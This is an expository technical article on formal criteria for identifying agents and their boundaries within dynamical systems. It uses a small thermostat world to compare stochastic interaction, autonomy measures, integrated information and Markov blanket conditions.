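# How to find an agent in a dynamical system: formal criteria for goal-directed subsystems

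## The problem: a world of variables with no agent marked

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule that gives the next state from the present one. Planetary orbits, the chemistry of a cell and a running computer program all fit this description. Some things inside such systems appear to pursue goals, such as a bacterium swimming towards sugar or a thermostat holding a room near 20 degrees, while others, such as a stone, do not. Yet the same laws cover all three, and none of the variables that describe the world is labelled "agent". Researchers in artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in any medium, including simulations), information theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they could reason) have proposed formal criteria for distinguishing agents from other things using only the dynamics.

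We start with the complete dynamics of a world and a list of the variables X₁, …, Xₙ that make up its state. A criterion should return every set of variables that forms a goal-directed part, if there are any, along with each part's goal and how goal-directed it is. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, poses the question for small artificial universes whose laws are the same nearly everywhere. He remarks that regions of space with humans in them must differ somehow from the rest, since they are usually far more dangerous. Following earlier literature, he takes agents to be entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. He formally defines entity, action and perception, but does not define goal pursuit. The criterion should return a degree because the answer need not be yes or no. *Agents and Devices* (2018), for example, holds that any physical system can be described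 either as an agent or as a device that responds mechanically to its inputs, and gives a probability for each description.

Agent-foundations researchers want such a criterion for AI systems because it could in theory establish whether a system is or contains an agent, according to the research outline *Defining agents*. The outline also says that locating the agent would probably mean locating its model of the world and its values. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes a further hope, that formal counts could replace informal arguments about how likely dangerous kinds of model are.

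### Theories that start with the line already drawn

Most formal work on agents avoids this problem because it takes as given the agent that a criterion ought to find. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, the environment supplies a state, the agent picks an action, the environment responds with a reward and a new state, and the cycle repeats. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this loop as the central picture of the field. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* likewise lists an agent, an environment and a goal as the three essential components of its model of intelligence.

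Practitioners have a rule of thumb, given in the study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. By this rule, a robot's motors and an animal's muscles are part of the environment. But applying the rule requires knowing what the agent is, so it can only refine a boundary that has already been drawn. The interaction loop does not identify the agent either. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes the textbook setting as a dynamical system whose state space has two halves, each taking an input from the other at every step, and notes that the setting is symmetrical. Swapping the names "action" and "observation" would make the environment the agent.

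Physical agents do not come with such a line. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that the agent of reinforcement learning is immortal and has resources independent of its environment's, whereas the world can modify or destroy a real agent. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey the obstacles to a theory of good reasoning for agents that are physical systems among others. They compare Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who acts in the real world. Alexei sends button presses and receives pixels, and he can treat the game as a function and look for the best input. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to influence, and her choice is another fact about it. In their account, embedded agents like Emmy have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and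 consist of parts similar to those of the environment.

Decision theory is hard to apply to such a world. In its simplest form, a rational agent takes the action a with the highest value f(a). This requires that a can vary while everything else stays fixed. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* shows how this can fail, using an agent that chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. Because the agent is part of the world it reasons about, it can also reason about its own output. A statement "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so if the agent takes the five, then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true. Löb's theorem, a result about provability, implies that an agent of this design will find such a proof if it has enough time to search, and will take the five as a result. *Embedded Agency* also describes two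 robots that run the same code after the same experiences. Whether one of them controls one action or two depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) formally describes an embodied agent's sensors, policy and actuators as a subset of the environment's state. The problem is to find that subset, and placing an agent in the world does not solve it. Orseau and Ring imagine an agent as a square of cells in a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell updates by the same rule, based on the cells around it. The modeller chooses the square, but Orseau and Ring write that its boundary may blur or vanish once the run begins. They include "where is the boundary?" among the questions that can be asked within their framework.

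Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, consider a grid of cells in which the next state of any finite patch depends only on the patch and a finite border around it. They prove that if the border of an automaton's internal state coincides with its inputs, the automaton relates to the rest of the grid as an agent does to its environment in the standard theory with partial observation. But the modeller still chooses which cells make up the automaton, and having inputs doesn't single out an agent, because every patch has a border. Other papers make the choice explicit. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) acknowledges that any partition is possible in principle and adopts one, and in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) the observer specifies the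 agent and environment as two subsystems at the start. Baltieri (2023), in *First-principles definitions of agents*, finds the same gap in several well-known proposals: one has no clear rule for generating divisions, another assumes that the agent is already known, and a third needs someone to choose the variables beforehand.

### A world small enough to check by hand

The thermostat world has three variables. The temperature T takes the values 0 to 4. The heater H is −1 (cooling), 0 (off) or +1 (heating). A bystander bit C is 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with either. The state space, the set of all possible states, therefore has 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 members. With a prime for the value one step later, the rule is:

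- T′ = T + H, kept within 0 to 4
- H′ = sign(2 − T′), which is +1 below 2, 0 at 2 and −1 above 2
- C′ = 1 − C

This map is deterministic, so each state has exactly one successor. If the room starts cold with the heater set the wrong way, at (T, H, C) = (0, −1, 0), the temperature cannot fall further, the heater switches over, and the next state is (0, +1, 1). The system then moves to (1, +1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), after which only C changes. If the room starts at the right temperature with the heater running, at (2, +1, 1), it overshoots to (3, −1, 0) and then cools to (2, 0, 1).

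All 15 combinations of T and H end at T = 2, H = 0. The table gives the number of steps each one takes.

| | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = −1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| H = 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| H = +1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Three steps are always enough. After the first step, H equals sign(2 − T) whatever its earlier value, so only five of the 15 combinations remain possible. T is then at most two units from 2 and moves one unit closer each step, so it reaches 2 within two more steps.

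Many criteria need a rule that involves chance. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. If C flipped with probability 0.9 and stayed the same with probability 0.1, the thermostat world would be a Markov chain in which every state has two possible successors. A deterministic map is the special case in which each state has a single successor with probability 1.

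One could also number the 30 states and write the rule as a table. A factorisation is a way of writing each state as a unique combination of values of several variables, called factors. T, H and C are one factorisation, and there are others. A division then assigns the factors to parts, for example {H} to one part and {T, C} to another. If H is the part under test, it is the subsystem and {T, C} is its environment. Two parts are coupled when the next state of one depends on the present state of the other. Here T and H are coupled in both directions, and C is coupled to neither.

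### Bits, interventions and programs

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X with probabilities p(x), it is S(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). (Textbooks usually write entropy as H, but here H is the heater.) If both values of C are equally likely, C has an entropy of 1 bit. A temperature variable with five equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

The mutual information between two variables, I(X; Y) = S(X) + S(Y) − S(X, Y), is the number of bits that knowing one saves in describing the other. Suppose all 15 combinations of T and H are equally likely at the start. Then T and H are independent, and their mutual information is 0 bits. After one step, H is a function of T and their mutual information is 1.52 bits. After two steps it is 1.37 bits, and after three it is 0 again because T and H have both stopped varying. When a heater holds the temperature perfectly,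 the two share no information, so someone who starts recording late will find no statistical trace of control.

X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when, once Z is known, learning X gives no further information about Y, or I(X; Y | Z) = 0. The current temperature T helps predict the next heater setting H′, since if the room is freezing now, the heater will be on next. But once the next temperature T′ is known, T adds nothing to the prediction, because T′ alone determines H′.

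Correlations alone do not show what causes what. That requires interventions, in which one sets a variable or a rule by hand and sees what changes downstream. The usual notation, also used in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, is do(H = +1). One step after the uniform start, observing H = +1 makes it certain that the room is colder than 2, whereas setting H = +1 leaves the probability of that at 2/5. Setting H = +1 does raise the next temperature, unless the room is already at 4. One can also intervene on a rule. Replacing sign(2 − T′) with sign(3 − T′) makes the room settle at 3.

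Description length is the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed language. Its idealised form is algorithmic complexity, which Lewandowski and colleagues define as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and halts. A program of about one line ("alternate 0 and 1") can output a million steps of the bystander bit, while a million tosses of a fair coin almost always need a program of about a million bits. Two descriptions of the same behaviour can also differ in length. A look-up table for the heater with a row for every possible sequence of ten temperature readings would have 5¹⁰ rows, nearly ten million, but the single expression sign(2 − T) describes the same behaviour. Changing the programming language shifts the complexity of every string by at most a fixed constant, which hardly matters for long strings but, for a world of 30 states, can be larger than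 any difference one hoped to measure.

### What a criterion has to settle

We still have to choose how to divide the system into a part and its surroundings. With three factors, there are six ways to choose a part that leaves something outside it. With n factors, there are 2ⁿ − 2, which is over a million for 20 factors. {H} looks like the natural choice for a thermostat, but {H, C} contains the same mechanism plus a variable that plays no role in it. {T} is also a candidate, since we can describe the temperature as acting on the heater until the heater turns off. One guide is stochastic interaction, which is the information lost, in bits per step, when we predict each part from its own past alone.

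Finding the agent also requires choosing a test. The thermostat world as a whole is an optimising system, meaning that it moves from many starting states to a small target set and does so again after disturbances, but this doesn't identify which part is responsible. *Mathematical approaches to the study of agents* uses three requirements: individuality, goal-directedness and interactional asymmetry, which means that agent and environment do not act on each other in the same way. Each has several formal versions. If {H} and {H, C} both pass, one needs a tie-break. The obvious one is to prefer the simpler description, but which description is simpler depends again on the choice of language.

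A good criterion should not depend on labels added by hand. H looks like the controller largely because the variables are called "temperature" and "heater", and the criterion should give the same answer if they are renamed X and Y.

A formal criterion should also not count rocks as agents. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's puzzle about what separates a rock rolling down a hill from a thermostat. We can always say that the rock's goal is to roll down the hill. A broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. So finding a goal that fits a system's behaviour is not evidence that the system is an agent.

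In the thermostat world these two demands conflict. A marble sits in a tray that has a hollow in the middle and is filled with thick syrup. X is the marble's position and Y is its velocity. Its next position is its current position plus its velocity, limited by the walls of the tray. The syrup damps out any initial push within one step, after which the velocity points towards the hollow. In suitable units, these equations are identical to the thermostat's. A criterion that uses only the equations must give the same result for both, so it either counts the marble as an agent or excludes the thermostat. Telling them apart requires further facts, such as what the heater's rule would have been if heating had cooled the room.

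The remaining demand is that the verdict should not depend on arbitrary choices, and Abel and colleagues argue that no criterion can meet it. They say that calling a system an agent requires choosing a boundary, a set of causal variables, a principle for which goals count as meaningful, and a class of changes that count as adaptation, and that each choice is arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the perspective rather than of the system. That is a drawback of the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Virgo and Biehl, in *Project: Bayesian Agents in a Physical World*, take an intermediate position: some systems can be consistently interpreted as agents, perhaps in several ways, and others cannot.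 If they are right, we can still meet a weaker demand by stating every choice, varying it, and checking whether the verdict changes. A convenient first check is whether the bystander bit C gains or loses a goal when one switches programming languages, since that would mean the criterion is measuring the language.

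## Splitting a system into coupled parts with their own dynamics

Assigning factors to parts is easy, but most assignments produce parts that can't be studied in isolation. A part has its own dynamics to the extent that its present state alone is enough to predict its next one. In the thermostat world, this holds exactly for the bystander bit C. It fails for the heater, because the heater's next setting also depends on the room's temperature. Intermediate cases require a measure of degree, and the available measures give different results for the heater and the room.

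### Near-decomposability and lumpability

In 1961 Herbert Simon and Albert Ando described nearly decomposable systems, whose variables fall into groups with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. Simon's example was a building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin ones. Heat spreads quickly through each room, almost independently of the other rooms. Much later the rooms drift towards a common temperature, and one number per room is enough to describe the drift. *Structural properties of Markov chains with weak and strong interactions* (1999) studies a related formal model with transition rates of the form ε⁻¹A + B, where A covers fast motion inside separate blocks, B governs the slow components, and ε shrinks towards zero.

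Near-decomposability does not specify how weak a link must be to count as weak. This hardly matters in the thermostat world. T and H are strongly linked, since one step of heating moves the temperature by a quarter of its range, and neither is linked to C at all.

Kemeny and Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains* contains a stricter test, lumpability, with a yes-or-no answer. Sort the states of a Markov chain into blocks, for instance one block for each temperature. The chain is lumpable into these blocks if, for every pair of blocks a and b, the total probability of moving into b,

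Σ_{x′ in b} p(x′ | x),

is the same for every state x in a. The sequence of blocks is then a Markov chain itself, and someone who sees only the blocks would predict the next block no better by learning the exact state.

The blocks of equal T fail the test, since from T = 2 the temperature can go to 1, 2 or 3 depending on the heater. The blocks of equal H also fail. The blocks of equal C pass, and so do the 15 blocks that fix both T and H. If we discard the first step, the blocks of equal T pass too, because from then on H equals sign(2 − T) and the temperature alone fixes the next temperature. The room therefore has dynamics of its own on the remaining states. The controller still doesn't, because the heater setting doesn't fix the next setting. When H = +1, T can be 0, after which heating continues, or 1, after which it stops.

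Weinstein (2025), in *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, works in the opposite direction, building a whole from two parts that each have their own rule. The parts may share variables. Each part applies its rule to its private variables, and an operation such as addition combines the two parts' contributions to the shared ones, as forces on a body add up. A system is reducible to two such parts if some pair of rules produces it when coupled. Weinstein proves that a rule can be reducible while the same rule applied twice is not. For example, suppose x affects a shared variable s in one step, and s affects y in the next. Over two steps, y depends directly on x, which lies outside y's part. Whether a division is legitimate can therefore depend on the length of the time step the modeller chose.

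### Stochastic interaction

Lumpability either holds exactly or fails, so it can't measure how close a system comes to satisfying it. Ay and Wennekers (2001) give a graded measure in *Dynamical properties of strongly interacting Markov chains*. Researchers had usually quantified dependence by comparing the joint distribution of the variables at one moment with the distribution they would have if they were independent. Ay (2001) points out that this comparison is spatial and misses what happens over time. For example, if two bits each copy the other's previous value and all four combinations are equally likely, the bits are independent at every moment, even though each bit's next value depends entirely on the other's current value.

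Write S(X | Y) for the uncertainty left about X once Y is known. For a division into parts U and V, the stochastic interaction is

S(U′ | U) + S(V′ | V) − S(U′, V′ | U, V).

The first two terms are the uncertainties that remain when we predict each part from its own present state, and the third is what remains when we use everything. The same quantity is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which counts the extra bits per observation that one pays for predicting with the wrong distribution:

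Σ p(u, v) Σ p(u′, v′ | u, v) log₂ [ p(u′, v′ | u, v) / ( p(u′ | u) p(v′ | v) ) ]

The outer sum runs over present states and the inner sum over next states. The full rule serves as the true distribution, and the wrong model treats the two parts as isolated from each other. For the two copying bits, each part's next state has 1 bit of uncertainty given only that part's present state, while the whole system's next state has none given the present state of both, so the interaction is 2 bits. The interaction also depends on the weights p(u, v), because the one-part rule p(u′ | u) averages over the possible states of V.

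### Why modular models predict better from few samples

Kolchinsky and Rocha (2011) show in *Prediction and Modularity in Dynamical Systems* that choosing the division with the least interaction between parts is not a sound way to split a system. An undivided system always has an interaction of 0, and merging two parts never raises the interaction, so this method tends to favour large parts. Earlier researchers added penalties for large parts, but Kolchinsky and Rocha consider these ad hoc and derive a penalty from the problem of learning.

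Suppose that someone observes N transitions of a system and fits one model per division, with each part's next state depending only on that part. Each model then predicts a new transition. Its expected error above the unavoidable minimum, called the risk, is approximately

interaction + d / 2N,

where d is the number of parameters. The first term is the price of ignoring the coupling, and no amount of data reduces it. The second is the price of not yet knowing the parameters. If the model of a part is a full table of transition probabilities, a part with n states needs n(n − 1) parameters, so large parts are expensive to learn.

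Kolchinsky and Rocha's example is a network of four binary nodes. Nodes 1 and 2 depend only on each other, while nodes 3 and 4 also receive input from outside their pair, so dividing the network into {1, 2} and {3, 4} loses 0.5 bits. The divided model needs 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 parameters, against 16 × 15 = 240 for the undivided one. With N samples, the undivided model becomes better when 240/(2N) drops below 0.5 + 24/(2N), at N = 216; they report a switch at about 215. With only one or two samples, the best model treats all four nodes as separate. Nodes 1 and 2 merge at about three samples, and nodes 3 and 4 at about four. The best division of the same network therefore depends on how much data the observer has.

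They also add up the advantage of the best division over the undivided model throughout learning, and call this total modularity. For two bits that copy each other with probability p and otherwise keep their values, total modularity falls as p rises and grows without bound as p approaches 0.

In the thermostat world, with all states equally likely, the formula favors separating T and H when there is little data and merging them when there is more. Separate tables for T and H need 20 + 6 = 26 parameters, and a joint table needs 210. Splitting them loses 2.74 bits, as calculated below, so the formula favors the joint model after about 34 transitions. The formula is accurate only for large N, so the exact number means little. C stays outside with any amount of data, because including it would add hundreds of parameters and save no bits. This improves on bare stochastic interaction, which is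 0 whether C is included or left out.

Kolchinsky and Rocha acknowledge that the penalty depends on the kind of model. A modeller who considered only short arithmetic rules for the temperature would need far fewer parameters than one who filled in tables, and could merge the heater with the room sooner.

### One walker or two

Kolchinsky and Rocha group variables that someone has already chosen. In *Some ways to see two in one*, Biehl and Polani (2013) instead start from a Markov chain with numbered states and no variables. They look for a pair of coordinates that together identify every state and have the least stochastic interaction.

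The test case is a walker on a small grid with wrapped edges, so a step off the right side brings it back on the left. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, each with probability 1/4. On the 3×3 grid, the walker spends equal time in all nine cells in the long run. Its four moves lead to four different cells, which leaves log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the next position.

We can take the row and the column as the two parts. Half of all moves are horizontal, so the row stays the same with probability 1/2 and changes to each of the other two rows with probability 1/4. The uncertainty about the next row is therefore ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The column has the same uncertainty, so the interaction is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit.

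We can also number the rows r and the columns c from 0 to 2 and describe each cell by its diagonals u = r + c and v = r − c, both counted modulo 3, so that 3 becomes 0 and −1 becomes 2. Each cell still has its own pair (u, v). A step down raises both u and v by one, and a step up lowers both. A step to the right raises u and lowers v, and a step to the left does the reverse. So u and v each go up or down with equal probability, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each part has 1 bit of uncertainty and the whole has 2, so the interaction is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Biehl and Polani observe that the single walker now looks exactly like two independent walkers, each moving among three positions.

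Describing the row and column separately loses one bit of information, namely that exactly one of them changes at each step. This loss doesn't come from coupling in the strict sense, since the present column doesn't help predict the next row, and both coordinates are lumpable. The coordinates are dependent because a single random draw determines both next values. Stochastic interaction counts such shared noise along with coupling, so if every state has positive probability, zero interaction is a stronger condition than lumpability.

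On the other grids, row and column again cost 1 bit. The best coordinates that Biehl and Polani found do better:

| Grid | Number of states in each part | Least interaction (bits) | Parts that are Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×3 | 2 and 3 | 0.19 | only the 3-state part |
| 2×4 | 2 and 4 | 0 | both |
| 3×3 | 3 and 3 | 0 | both |
| 3×4 | 3 and 4 | 0.43 | only the 3-state part |
| 3×4 | 2 and 6 | 0.31 | both |

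Colouring the grid like a chessboard makes the 2×4 result easy to verify. Every move flips the colour of the walker's cell, and how the column changes doesn't depend on the colour. Colour and column together identify the cell, and their interaction is 0. On the 3×4 grid a diagonal passes through all twelve cells before it closes, so there are no separate diagonals to use as blocks.

Biehl and Polani distinguish three classes of system. Systems in the first class split cleanly into two Markov chains that do not interact (the 2×4 and 3×3 grids). In the second, the parts interact however the system is divided, but the best division still gives two Markov chains (the 3×4 grid, with parts of 2 and 6 states). In the third, the best division leaves interaction and also a part that is not a Markov chain, so that part's past can help predict its future even when its present state is known (the 2×3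 grid). The 3×4 grid moves to the third class if its parts must have 3 and 4 states. Biehl and Polani suggest that systems with no clean split might count as fundamentally integrated units.

Biehl and Polani find the minima by brute force. Each candidate arranges the states in a rectangular table whose rows are the values of one part and whose columns are the values of the other. They compute the interaction for every candidate, keep those with the lowest, and test the resulting parts for lumpability. Reordering the rows or columns makes no difference, so there are (mn)!/(m! n!) candidates for a table of m rows and n columns. The 3×3 grid has 10,080 candidates, and the 3×4 grid has over three million with parts of 3 and 4 states. The 30 states of the thermostat world would have about 10²⁰ with parts of 2 and 15 states. Biehl and Polani concede that the search is not feasible in practice and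 leave open whether a cleverer search would be.

### What it costs to separate a heater from its room

In the thermostat world, suppose first that all states are equally likely. If we know only that the temperature is 1, 2 or 3, the three heater settings lead to three different temperatures, which leaves 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the next temperature. At 0 or 4, two of the settings lead to the same temperature, which leaves 0.92 bits. The average for the temperature is 1.32 bits. If we know only that the heater is off, its next setting is +1, 0 or −1 with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, which leaves 1.52 bits. If it is heating or cooling, the probabilities are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 in some order, which leaves 1.37 bits. The average for the heater is 1.42 bits. Knowing both T and H leaves no uncertainty, so splitting them adds 1.32 + 1.42 = 2.74 bits of uncertainty. Splitting {T, H} from C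 adds none.

The result is different under the stationary distribution, which the dynamics leave unchanged and which Biehl and Polani use for their walkers. Once the room has settled, each variable can be predicted perfectly from its own current value, so splitting them loses 0 bits. The coupling disappears from the measure even before the room settles. The loss is 0.80 bits one step after the uniform start and 0 after two steps, when the room is still too warm or too cold in two cases out of five. By then each temperature occurs with a different heater setting, so either variable is enough to predict both.

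The size of the interaction therefore depends on both the dynamics and a distribution over states. Kolchinsky and Rocha illustrate the same problem with two systems of two bits. In one, each bit copies the other, and in the other, each bit flips its own value. Started from (0, 1) or (1, 0), both systems alternate between these two states, so observation alone can't distinguish them. Kolchinsky and Rocha solve this by intervening. In what they call causal risk, the learner trains on states set by hand, uniformly at random, and then predicts the system in the states it normally visits. For the settled thermostat, a model of T alone trained this way gives probability 1/3 to the temperature staying at 2, and a model of H alone gives probability 1/5 to the heater staying off. Even with unlimited data, the split then produces a loss of log₂ 3 + log₂ 5, or about 3.91 bits, which reveals the coupling.

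Even with interventions, a method that minimises interaction between parts will put the heater and room in one part as soon as it detects their coupling, and better evidence of control strengthens the case for merging them. In the thermostat world, the method can separate the whole control loop from the bystander, but it does not divide the loop itself. Biehl and Polani wanted parts that could represent an agent and its environment, and they call their examples inconclusive on that point.

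### How far a part determines itself

If an agent must interact with its environment, a criterion has to permit coupling. Markov blankets do so by letting inside and outside interact through a set of boundary variables. Another approach takes a division as given and asks how much of a part's future comes from the part itself. *Autonomy* (2008), by Nils Bertschinger and colleagues, proposes measures of this kind. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, develop them into a method for finding biological individuals, including ones without a membrane, such as ant colonies. Let Y be the state of the part and E the state of its environment. The three basic quantities are

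- A = I(Y′; Y | E), what the part's present adds to a prediction of its future once the environment is known
- A* = I(Y′; Y), what the part's present contributes when we ignore the environment
- nC = I(Y′; E | Y), what the environment adds once the part is known

The measure A in *Autonomy* conditions on the environment's whole history, whereas Krakauer and colleagues mostly use the environment's present state. When nC is 0, the part is informationally closed, as the row of the 3×3 walker is. If every state has positive probability, informational closure is the same condition as lumpability.

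When a part and its environment carry the same information, A attributes it to the environment and A* to the part. According to *Autonomy*, A is suitable when the part cannot influence its environment and the two don't act jointly, and A* is suitable when the part fully controls its environment. If each influences the other, observation alone cannot show which one caused a correlation. The article defines a causal version for cases where the structure of the interaction is known, but joint effects remain a problem even then. Suppose the part's next bit is 1 exactly when its present bit differs from the environment's, and both present bits are random. Neither present bit alone gives any information about the next one, so A* is 0, while A and nC are both 1 bit, and there is no fact about which of the two was responsible.

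The total information that part and environment have about the part's future can be divided up in two ways, which gives the identity

A* + nC = A + I(Y′; E).

The difference A* − A is called non-trivial informational closure. It is large when a part is hard to influence because it already carries information about its environment. In the journal version, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) associate A* with organisms, which have internalised much about their environment, and A with colonial individuals, which depend on continual interaction with theirs. They use nC for environmentally driven forms, such as a fluid vortex maintained by a temperature gradient.

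These labels apply too broadly. In one of their simulated examples, an environment bit keeps its value with a probability of about 0.98 per step. Suppose the part only copies that bit. Its own state has no influence on its future, so A is 0. Yet A* is 0.87 bits, because the bit changes slowly and successive copies are usually the same. By this measure, a passive thermometer in a slowly warming room would also be classified as an organism.

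For the thermostat world, with all 30 states equally likely, the values in bits are:

| Part | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| {H} | 0.10 | 0.68 | 1.42 |
| {T} | 1.00 | 2.06 | 1.32 |
| {C} | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| {H, C} | 1.10 | 1.68 | 1.42 |
| {T, H} | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |
| {T, H, C} | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 |

The heater scores lowest of the three single variables on both measures of autonomy, below the room and even the bystander. This is because a good controller's next setting should depend on the state of the room and hardly at all on its own previous setting. Self-determination in this sense, which even a stone has plenty of, is closer to memory or inertia than to pursuing a goal.

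### Where to stop

To find a boundary, Krakauer and colleagues propose moving variables from the environment into the part one at a time and checking whether autonomy rises. But A and A* never fall when a part grows. In the table, adding C to {T, H} raises both by one bit, although C has nothing to do with the thermostat. The 2020 version acknowledges that these measures cannot locate precise boundaries without a penalty for size.

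Krakauer and colleagues also suggest requiring that nC fall as autonomy rises, which works better here. Adding T to {H} reduces nC from 1.42 to 0, and then adding C reduces it no further, so the part stops growing at {T, H}. Adding T or H to {C} raises nC, so C remains alone. This is the same division that has zero stochastic interaction, with the controller and the room in one part.

*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the idea to simulated species populations. It defines an individual as a subsystem that predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and less well if anything is added to it. This requires a measure that can decrease as the subsystem grows, so neither A nor A* works unmodified.

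Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, has a measure with that property, Φ, which is positive only if every way of cutting a system in two destroys some of the causes and effects within it. *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (2017) places a system's causal borders at the local maxima of Φ. A set that includes C along with the thermostat would have a Φ of 0, because cutting C off destroys no causes or effects. But researchers have turned the idea into several different formulas. *Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) compared six of them on simulated eight-node networks, and no two agreed consistently across all the analyses.

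Two identical thermostats in identical rooms, started in the same state, go through the same sequence of states forever. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) notes that no informational property of their contents can tell such exact copies apart. Measures such as A* avoid this problem because they assess one candidate at a time, but they also don't determine whether there are two individuals or one. The paper instead measures separation under interventions. If someone warms one room and the other thermostat carries on as before, the thermostats are two individuals.

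## Drawing the boundary with Markov blankets

Methods that minimise the interaction between parts end up merging a controller with whatever it controls. Markov blankets avoid this by allowing any amount of interaction across a boundary, as long as all of it passes through certain variables. They sort the variables of a world into four groups:

- internal variables (i), which have no direct contact with the outside
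- sensory variables (s), through which the outside affects the inside
- active variables (a), through which the inside affects the outside
- external variables (e), which are everything else

The sensory and active variables form the blanket, and together with the internal variables they make up the candidate part. The blanket need not be a physical surface. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person looking at an object. Activity in the visual cortex is internal, the object's location is external, and the states of the retina and the eye muscles form the blanket between them.

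In the thermostat world, the heater H responds to the temperature and changes it directly, so H is both sensory and active. This leaves the part {H} with no internal variables. We need a fourth variable to show how blankets work.

### Two conditions with the same name

The static form of the blanket condition concerns a single moment. Once we know the blanket, the inside should give no further information about the outside:

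I(i; e | s, a) = 0

The probabilities here come from the stationary distribution. The one-step dynamic form concerns the rule instead:

I(i′, a′; e | i, s, a) = 0 and I(e′, s′; i | e, s, a) = 0

The first equation means that the outside can directly affect the next state of the part's sensors, but not of the rest of the part. The second means that the inside has no direct effect on the outside or on the sensors.

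The one-step form can hold exactly while the other fails completely. Suppose that a coin toss switches a heater on or off at each step. The room is warm if the heater was on one step ago, and a log shows the heater's setting from one step ago. A slow thermometer shows whether the room was warm one step ago. The heater is active, the log internal, the thermometer sensory and the room external. The log and the room never affect each other, so the one-step form holds. But both reflect the toss from one step ago, while the heater reflects the current toss and the thermometer reflects the toss from two steps ago. The log therefore determines the room's state, while the two blanket variables give no information about it, so I(i; e | s, a) is 1 bit, the most that two binary variables can share.

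Conversely, the static form can hold when the one-step form fails. Suppose one of the two bits that copy each other is internal, the other is external, and two idle coins form the blanket. If all combinations are equally likely, the static form holds because the bits are independent at every moment, but the one-step form fails by 1 bit.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found both forms in the literature under the name "Markov blanket" and proved that neither implies the other. Their examples have four continuous variables that decay towards zero while being driven by noise and by each other. For such systems, the static form requires the external–internal entry of the inverse covariance matrix to be zero. The first example satisfies only the one-step form. Every coupling that form permits has strength −2/3 and all others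 are absent, but the entry is −12/85, which amounts to only about 0.017 bits of shared information. The second satisfies only the static form. The permitted couplings are −1/2, and forbidden couplings of about −0.08, some of them directly between internal and external variables, bring the entry to exactly zero.

A third form of the condition, used in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025), requires the history of the inside to be independent of the history of the outside once we know the full history of the blanket. The heater meets this condition because its past settings determine both the log and the room. In general, this form follows from the one-step form if each variable has its own independent noise.

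The independence of inside and outside also relies on sensors depending directly only on the outside and the blanket, and actuators only on the inside and the blanket. Beck and Ramstead's general equations let a boundary variable depend on both sides at once, in which case the two sides may not be independent given the boundary's history. For example, if a boundary bit becomes 1 exactly when an internal bit differs from an external one, anyone who knows the boundary's history can work out the external bit from the internal one.

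### What the free energy principle counts as a thing

Blankets became prominent in this field through the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) state the principle for systems that sense and act on their environment and stay within a characteristic range of states. Such a system can be described as if it were inferring the causes of what it senses. They call this description of self-organisation "somewhat tautological". Free energy is an upper bound on surprise, −log p(b), which is large when the blanket is in an improbable state b. The argument starts by defining a thing as something a Markov blanket separates from its surroundings. This definition is what matters for locating boundaries, and whether internal states really work as beliefs is a separate question.

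Beck and Ramstead also use the blanket to define an object's type. Two objects are of the same type if their boundaries have the same statistics over time, so an object could keep its type even if everything inside it were replaced. These statistics include the object's policy, meaning how its actions depend on what it has sensed. They also include the environment's policy, so an object's type depends on its environment. For example, the same thermostat could be one type of object in a brick house and another in a tent.

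The environment has a policy because the definition is symmetrical. If we exchange inside with outside and sensors with actuators, the two one-step equations swap places and the condition still holds. A blanket around a thermostat is therefore also a blanket around the rest of the world, and we need another criterion to choose which side is the agent.

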